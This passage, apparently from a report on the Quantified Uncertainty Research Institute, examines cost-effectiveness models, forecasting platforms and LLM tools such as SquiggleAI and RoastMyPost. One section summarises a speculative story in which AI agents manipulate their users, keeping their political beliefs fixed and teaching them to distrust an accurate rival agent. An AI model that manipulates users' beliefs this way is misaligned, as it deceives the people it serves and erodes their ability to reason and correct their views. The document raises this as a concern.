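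Greater uncertainty about the input increased the expected benefit in GovAI's case, whereas greater uncertainty about the estimate reduces it in Karnofsky's formula. The two are compatible if the modeller took into account how rarely research groups change the course of history when choosing `0.001 to 0.1`. If the range comes only from thinking about GovAI, it still needs a large adjustment, and neither Guesstimate nor Squiggle makes one automatically.

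The adjustment matters most when people pick a winner from a list. Estimates that happen to be too high are more likely to reach the top, a problem called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten programmes are equally good, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, with errors about as wide as the range `5 to 50`. The programme that looks best will typically appear nearly three times as good as it is. The CAIS ranking may well be an example, since its top programme also has the least believable result.

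Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, accepted that naive estimates give too little weight to solid evidence, but proposed fixing this with a better model. It would start with an explicit distribution for how good projects usually are and update it, so that stronger evidence moves the result further. Karnofsky had doubted that people could do this well, because nobody knows which projects belong in the starting distribution. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with everything people do to help others. The choice is even harder for work on preventing human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* found that the value of such work is astronomical only under a few sets of assumptions, and that people who have little confidence in any one set should also have little confidence in any one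 estimate.

A better defence of written models is that other people can find their mistakes, which is a good reason to build them but not to trust the average they produce. Nolan's readers corrected his treatment of consumption, and CAIS's readers questioned the party. Multiplying Sempere's original figures for GovAI (12%, 30%, 90% and 5 percentage points) gives 0.16 percentage points, twice the total he published, so he seems to have multiplied by an extra 50%. A grantmaker's hunch could contain an equally large error that nobody could see.

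### Did the estimates change any decisions?

It is easy to show that people used the tools, but much harder to show that the tools changed their decisions. QURI reported in 2022 that the Future Fund had begun experimenting with Squiggle to estimate the value of grants, but Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, said that the fund used rough explicit calculations for only a minority of its grants. CAIS's modellers wrote that the models had assisted CAIS's evaluations and were meant to support its decisions, not determine them. They gave no example of a programme that CAIS started or dropped because of the models.

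Nolan wrote of his own work that upper and lower estimates for GiveWell's top charities wouldn't be very valuable, because giving them "doesn't influence any real world decisions". This makes sense if the Against Malaria Foundation looks at least seven times as good as GiveDirectly anyway. Ranges are more useful when two options are close, or when a funder has to decide whether more research is worth paying for.

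Large funders can also do explicit calculations without special software. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* includes an estimate for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, in people with tuberculosis. The estimate multiplies a 0.6% absolute reduction in mortality by 3.3 million patients to get about 19,900 deaths prevented a year.

In one documented case, models determined who received a grant. A volunteer group in Oxford spent the first months of 2017 deciding how to give away £10,000. *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, by the group's leaders, Sittler and Jacob L, describes how the group built "extremely speculative" models of four organisations and gave the money to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The four estimates differed by a factor of about 100. But the leaders had chosen the shortlist themselves, partly on hunches,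 after the team began to fall apart. They also spent about 800 hours on the project between them, a lot for a £10,000 grant.

The group's leaders found that it made much more progress once it started building models. Arguments went better when people had to say which input they would change, and one six-hour session on the final inputs may have been as productive as the first few weeks of the project. This is evidence about explicit models in general, not Guesstimate or Squiggle in particular, and it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours was the right choice.

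### Getting better inputs

The estimates in this section mostly rely on guesses by one person or a small group of acquaintances. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a more formal way to get the numbers. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks.

Murray and colleagues first choose a specific scenario and split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful one. Experts estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how they would change if an AI model reached a given score on a relevant test. They give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, first working separately, then discussing their reasons and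 estimating again. Because few people know both AI and the particular risk well, the team also uses large language models to produce estimates, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

The last step is Monte Carlo simulation, as in Guesstimate, so the main improvement is in the inputs. The expert procedure resembles Sempere's experiment but has a track record in other fields, such as environmental risk assessment. The procedure can still produce shared errors, especially if the language models learned from the same sources as the experts.

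Estimates of cyber damage are also easier to check than estimates of GovAI's effect on human survival. If a model predicts that AI will increase annual damage tenfold and recorded losses barely change, the modellers know to revise it. So far, though, they have little data on harm caused directly by AI, and they will have to keep relying mostly on judgement for catastrophes that have never happened.

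## What did QURI try in forecasting and in reasoning with AI?

Most guesses in a Guesstimate or Squiggle model are hard to check, but anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. Gooen opened Foretold, his forecasting platform, to effective altruists and LessWrong readers in October 2019.

*Introducing Foretold.io* (Gooen, 2019) describes a forecasting platform that accepted distributions of any shape, while most forecasting software accepted only probabilities or fairly simple distributions. Groups could also keep their questions private. Gooen had talked to several effective altruist organisations that made internal forecasts, and almost all of them used improvised systems in Google Docs. Foretold also let programs submit forecasts, and scored each one separately. The Future of Humanity Institute used it for internal predictions, and there was a tournament on the results of a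 survey of effective altruists.

LessWrong readers asked how Foretold differed from Metaculus. Gooen replied in the comments on *Introducing Foretold.io* that Metaculus was like one polished process for one long list of questions, while Foretold was for trying out different methods. He acknowledged that Foretold's separate communities did little to direct forecasters to a central set of valuable questions.

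### Predicting what a researcher will conclude

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment on Foretold that tested whether a group of forecasters could do some of the work of a skilled researcher. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and entered a distribution for how confident she expected to be in it after much more research.

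Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. She researched eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would research, so they had a reason to do their best on all of them. With enough prize money, the method could cover 100 claims with her researching only a few.

The average forecast of 19 people, recruited mainly through effective altruist events and other forecasting platforms, had a logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses scored about −4, nearly as bad as giving 5% to something that happens. A second group, hired through a website for small online tasks, did about as badly as those guesses.

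Asking the 19 forecasters cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly and yielded about 73% as much information per dollar. This implies that they provided about 87% as much information as she did in total. The cost estimate excludes the organisers' time.

Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have achieved most of it at a much lower cost. The organisers weren't sure why the early predictions helped most, but the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters, and later forecasters could see the earlier predictions. Averaging two or three distributions may also have helped mainly by widening an overconfident starting guess. If so, Van Nostrand could have got much of the benefit for free by widening her own ranges.

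The experiment measured how well people could predict Van Nostrand's conclusions, which is useful only if she was right about the history. She also read the forecasters' evidence, with their opinions and probabilities removed, before reaching those conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were trying to predict. The comparison between the two groups is also weak, because the organisers added the second group afterwards and didn't tell its members who would judge the claims. The 95% intervals for the two groups' scores also overlapped for 80–90% of the experiment, according to a footnote in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*.

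### A search engine for probabilities

By 2021 there were many forecasting platforms, and finding the chance of a particular event could mean searching a dozen sites. Metaforecast, which Sempere led from its launch in March 2021, put the platforms' questions in one place. It fetched new data every day, either through a platform's programming interface or by reading its web pages (Sempere and Gooen 2021, *Introducing Metaforecast*). At launch it covered about 2,100 active questions, more than half of them from Metaculus, and 17,000 public Guesstimate models. Its search only matched text, so searching for "nuclear war" could miss a question about an atomic attack.

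Each result had a rating of one to five stars, based on the platform, the number of forecasts and, for some betting markets, how much money was available to trade. The site's ratings combined the opinions of several people who knew the platforms. In Sempere's own version, a Metaculus question got two stars if it had fewer than 100 forecasts and four if it had more than 300. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, got four stars, and Guesstimate models got one. The team hoped to replace these judgements of quality with measured accuracy as more data became available.

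Metaforecast didn't merge similar questions into one forecast, because small differences in wording can change the answer. Suppose forecasters on one platform give a 30% chance that inflation will exceed 5% in at least one month next year, while those on another give a 10% chance that it will average more than 5% over the year. Both could be right, and their average of 20% would answer neither question. Even when two questions match exactly, someone has to decide how to weigh a market with £1,000 in bets against three forecasts on Metaculus. Sempere and Gooen thought this needed substantial research.

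A later version of Metaforecast had charts of past forecasts, dashboards that people could put on their own sites, and a programming interface that let other software download questions, probabilities and star ratings. QURI listed integrations with Twitter, Fletcher and the forecasting site Global Guessing, and an earlier one with the research tool Elicit. Development slowed once it depended mostly on Sempere's spare time, and well before QURI announced its closure, Metaforecast had stopped working.

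### From a plain request to a Squiggle model

QURI turned to large language models partly because its own tools were too hard to use. Even subject experts often struggled with the programming and made mistakes in their models. SquiggleAI, released in January 2025, lets someone type a question such as "What is the cost-effectiveness of a 10-person nonprofit subscribing to Slack Pro?" and get back a working Squiggle model.

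*Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) describes how the program works. It sends the user's request to a language model, at first Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with a long description of Squiggle, because the model knows little about the language. Claude writes a first draft of the code. The program runs the draft, returns any errors to Claude and repeats this until the code works. Claude can then check the results and revise anything suspicious, and then improve the explanations in the code. The user chooses how many times to repeat these last two steps. The process usually took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes and cost QURI $0.10 to $0.35.

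Gooen found that building a model with the tool took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of 2 to 3 hours. Few other people used the tool at first. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside the team ran it a total of 168 times.

The repair step can find code that doesn't run, but a model can run even if it contains an absurd assumption. One SquiggleAI model estimated that smoking gives a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in social benefits, which Gooen called clearly overconfident. He warned users not to trust the default distributions and noted that separate runs on the same question often gave very different results. He advised generating two to four models and then editing them heavily. *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a paper on turning plain descriptions into statistical models, also found that the models LLMs write are only sometimes good.

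SquiggleAI made estimates much easier to produce, but QURI had not shown that they were any better. It had no measure of their quality, since nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects. QURI had already identified this problem in *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* (2024), which argued that a written model can express far more than a single forecast but that there were no clear benchmarks for such models.

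### RoastMyPost and its false alarms

RoastMyPost, released in December 2025, checks documents instead of writing models. A user pastes in a draft or gives the address of a post, then chooses which checks to run. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) describes the main ones:

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Searches the web, then judges the claim | Often has too little context |
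| Fallacies | Compares the text with a list of common errors | Too critical, and doesn't search the web |
| Forecasts | Makes its own forecast and flags large differences | Handles only yes-or-no forecasts given as percentages |
| Mathematics | Recalculates the result | Mostly limited to simple arithmetic |
| Links | Tests whether the page exists | Doesn't test whether the page supports the claim |

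Most of these checks split a document into chunks and examine each one separately. This is fast but probably causes many of the false alarms. One user, Aidan Kankyoku, found that RoastMyPost had flagged a sentence in his introduction as unsupported, although most of the post went on to support it. It also criticised a view he had described only to argue against it. The fact check wrongly concluded that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps. Gooen thought it might have confused the number alive at one time with the number killed. Gooen agreed that some of the checks were wrong and said he would make the fallacy check less aggressive.

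False alarms are a serious problem for a tool like this because most claims in a careful draft are true. Suppose a post makes 100 claims, 5 of them false, and a checker catches 80% of the false ones but also flags 10% of the true ones. The author gets 4 useful warnings and about 10 useless ones. Kankyoku's experience was worse, since almost none of the flags he looked at warranted an edit.

Other users were happier with RoastMyPost, and one found it helpful for evaluating research. A commenter on *Announcing RoastMyPost* thought it was excellent at catching typos but got more value overall from asking Claude for feedback. Gooen recommended using it to flag possible problems for a person to review, but didn't consider it reliable enough to decide what to publish.

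### Asking the same question 400 times

SquiggleAI gives inconsistent answers, a common problem with language models. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that when models graded text, their scores varied so much between runs that some were almost arbitrary. In *Opinion Fuzzing*, Gooen proposed responding to this inconsistency by deliberately varying the question and studying how the answers change.

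His hypothetical example asks whether the United States will have more than 500 gigawatts of solar power capacity by 2030. The procedure goes like this:

1. Write the question in 20 different ways.
2. Choose five models from different companies.
3. Have each model answer from four perspectives, such as an energy analyst and a technology investor.
4. Run all 400 combinations and record the probabilities.
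5. Look for patterns in the spread, such as a model or a wording that consistently gives higher answers.

In the example, the median answer is 62% and the answers range from 35% to 85%. Asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the probability by about 12 percentage points. At the prices Gooen listed, 400 short answers would cost from about $0.11 to $3.80, depending on the model. He also suggested having a model run the study, starting with 50 varied queries and then using most of the budget to investigate anything odd.

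Averaging several answers is the simplest part of this method, and there is good evidence for it. The best program in a Metaculus contest in late 2024 collected eight forecasts from two models, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the other six. There is much less evidence for simulated perspectives, and Gooen wanted them tested before recommending them as a core part of the method. It is also unclear how to correct a bias once you find one. If one wording gives higher answers than another, you can't tell from the spread alone which wording gives the better forecast.

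Agreement among the models doesn't show that they are right either. They are trained in similar ways on much of the same text, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose each answer is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of 400 answers will typically be wrong by only 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the average will typically be wrong by about 19.5 points. The individual answers will still typically lie within 4 or 5 points of that average, so someone looking only at their spread would think the forecast was very reliable.

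### Better beliefs, or locked-in ones

In June 2024 Gooen published a long list of claims about forecasting with language models. He expected the models to be able to do almost every part of the work, from writing questions to judging results. He also thought they would be easier to study than people, because a researcher can run the same model hundreds of times or change the information it has. He expected AI forecasters to gradually dominate open platforms such as Metaculus, and worried that human forecasters would then leave.

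He was optimistic because he thought people who can forecast well make fewer foreseeable mistakes. Someone could find out in advance that certain books would probably turn them into a conspiracy theorist, and read something else. But he saw that the same ability could help a religious family work out how to make it nearly certain that its children stayed religious. Governments could use it to control their citizens, and companies could use it to exploit customers who had no comparable tools. He still thought the benefits would probably outweigh the harm, partly because people could use better forecasts to decide whether to keep improving the technology.

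He developed the darker possibility in a short piece of speculative fiction in March 2025. In the story, people in 2028 rely on AI agents that share their politics. The most accurate agent is slow, expensive and unpopular, and a rival has become very good at making its own users distrust the accurate one. At first the accurate agent's supporters win money by betting on their beliefs, but this advantage shrinks. The other agents learn to keep their users' beliefs fixed and compete for the few people who haven't chosen a side. Eventually most people with money or power have committed to an agent and let it manage their resources. Gooen called this "epistemic lock-in" and thought a great deal of it could happen within 30 years.

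The hopeful and dark versions differ largely on whether being wrong has serious enough consequences to change people's minds. In the story, AI greatly improves many short-term decisions, because people soon notice a bad investment or a lost bet. Religious and political beliefs rarely face such a test, so an AI agent could manage someone's savings very well while protecting their mistaken beliefs about other subjects. Gooen expected a mix of good and bad effects.

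### A wiki written by Claude

Gooen also experimented with the Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI safety, longtermism and related organisations. Claude wrote all of it. A basic page cost about $3 to $6 and a better one $10 to $30, far less than a researcher would charge.

Checking the pages was harder. Claude filled them with percentages and letter grades, and Gooen warned that any without a citation might well be a guess. He had noted elsewhere that reports drafted by language models often contain invented links and mathematical errors. He also suggested that readers use their own language models to search and summarise the wiki, which could make the problem worse if a summary kept the numbers but dropped the warning. Active maintenance of the wiki ended in May 2026, a month before QURI stopped its research.

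### What AI forecasters could do by 2026

Gooen's prediction about forecasting platforms looked accurate within about two years. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test for comparing them. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and programs. De Neufville reported both results in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he had since changed his mind. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he cautioned that such contests were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

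By November, AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so AI forecasters had greatly reduced the shortage of skilled people's time that the Foretold experiment tried to address.

AI systems were less reliable on the questions that matter most for QURI's kind of work. Traditional forecasting questions are about whether something will happen, while a cost-effectiveness estimate depends on how much difference a grant would make, which requires comparing a world with the grant to one without it. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does. The experts he talked to expected gradual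 improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a good conditional forecast may not show what caused what. Charities that receive a large grant might do better than others because funders pick promising charities. A forecast that they will do better could then be accurate even if the money made no difference. AI progress is also unusually hard to predict. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, but AI went on to solve one.

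In his 2024 list, Gooen also warned that the most likely way for nonprofit projects in this area, including QURI's, to fail was to have no impact. This could happen, for example, if language models improved faster than the software built around them. According to Alexander, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a small nonprofit would have to keep rebuilding its tools to keep even that lead.

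Stronger language models also led Gooen to doubt Squiggle, as he wrote in the comments on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. He had said in 2025 that most of the software behind SquiggleAI would work with another programming language, and that it could produce Python if users wanted. A language model that can write and run a simulation in Python doesn't need Squiggle for the calculation. Squiggle could still help people read and change the assumptions, but Gooen had found that complex models were hard to follow even in Squiggle.
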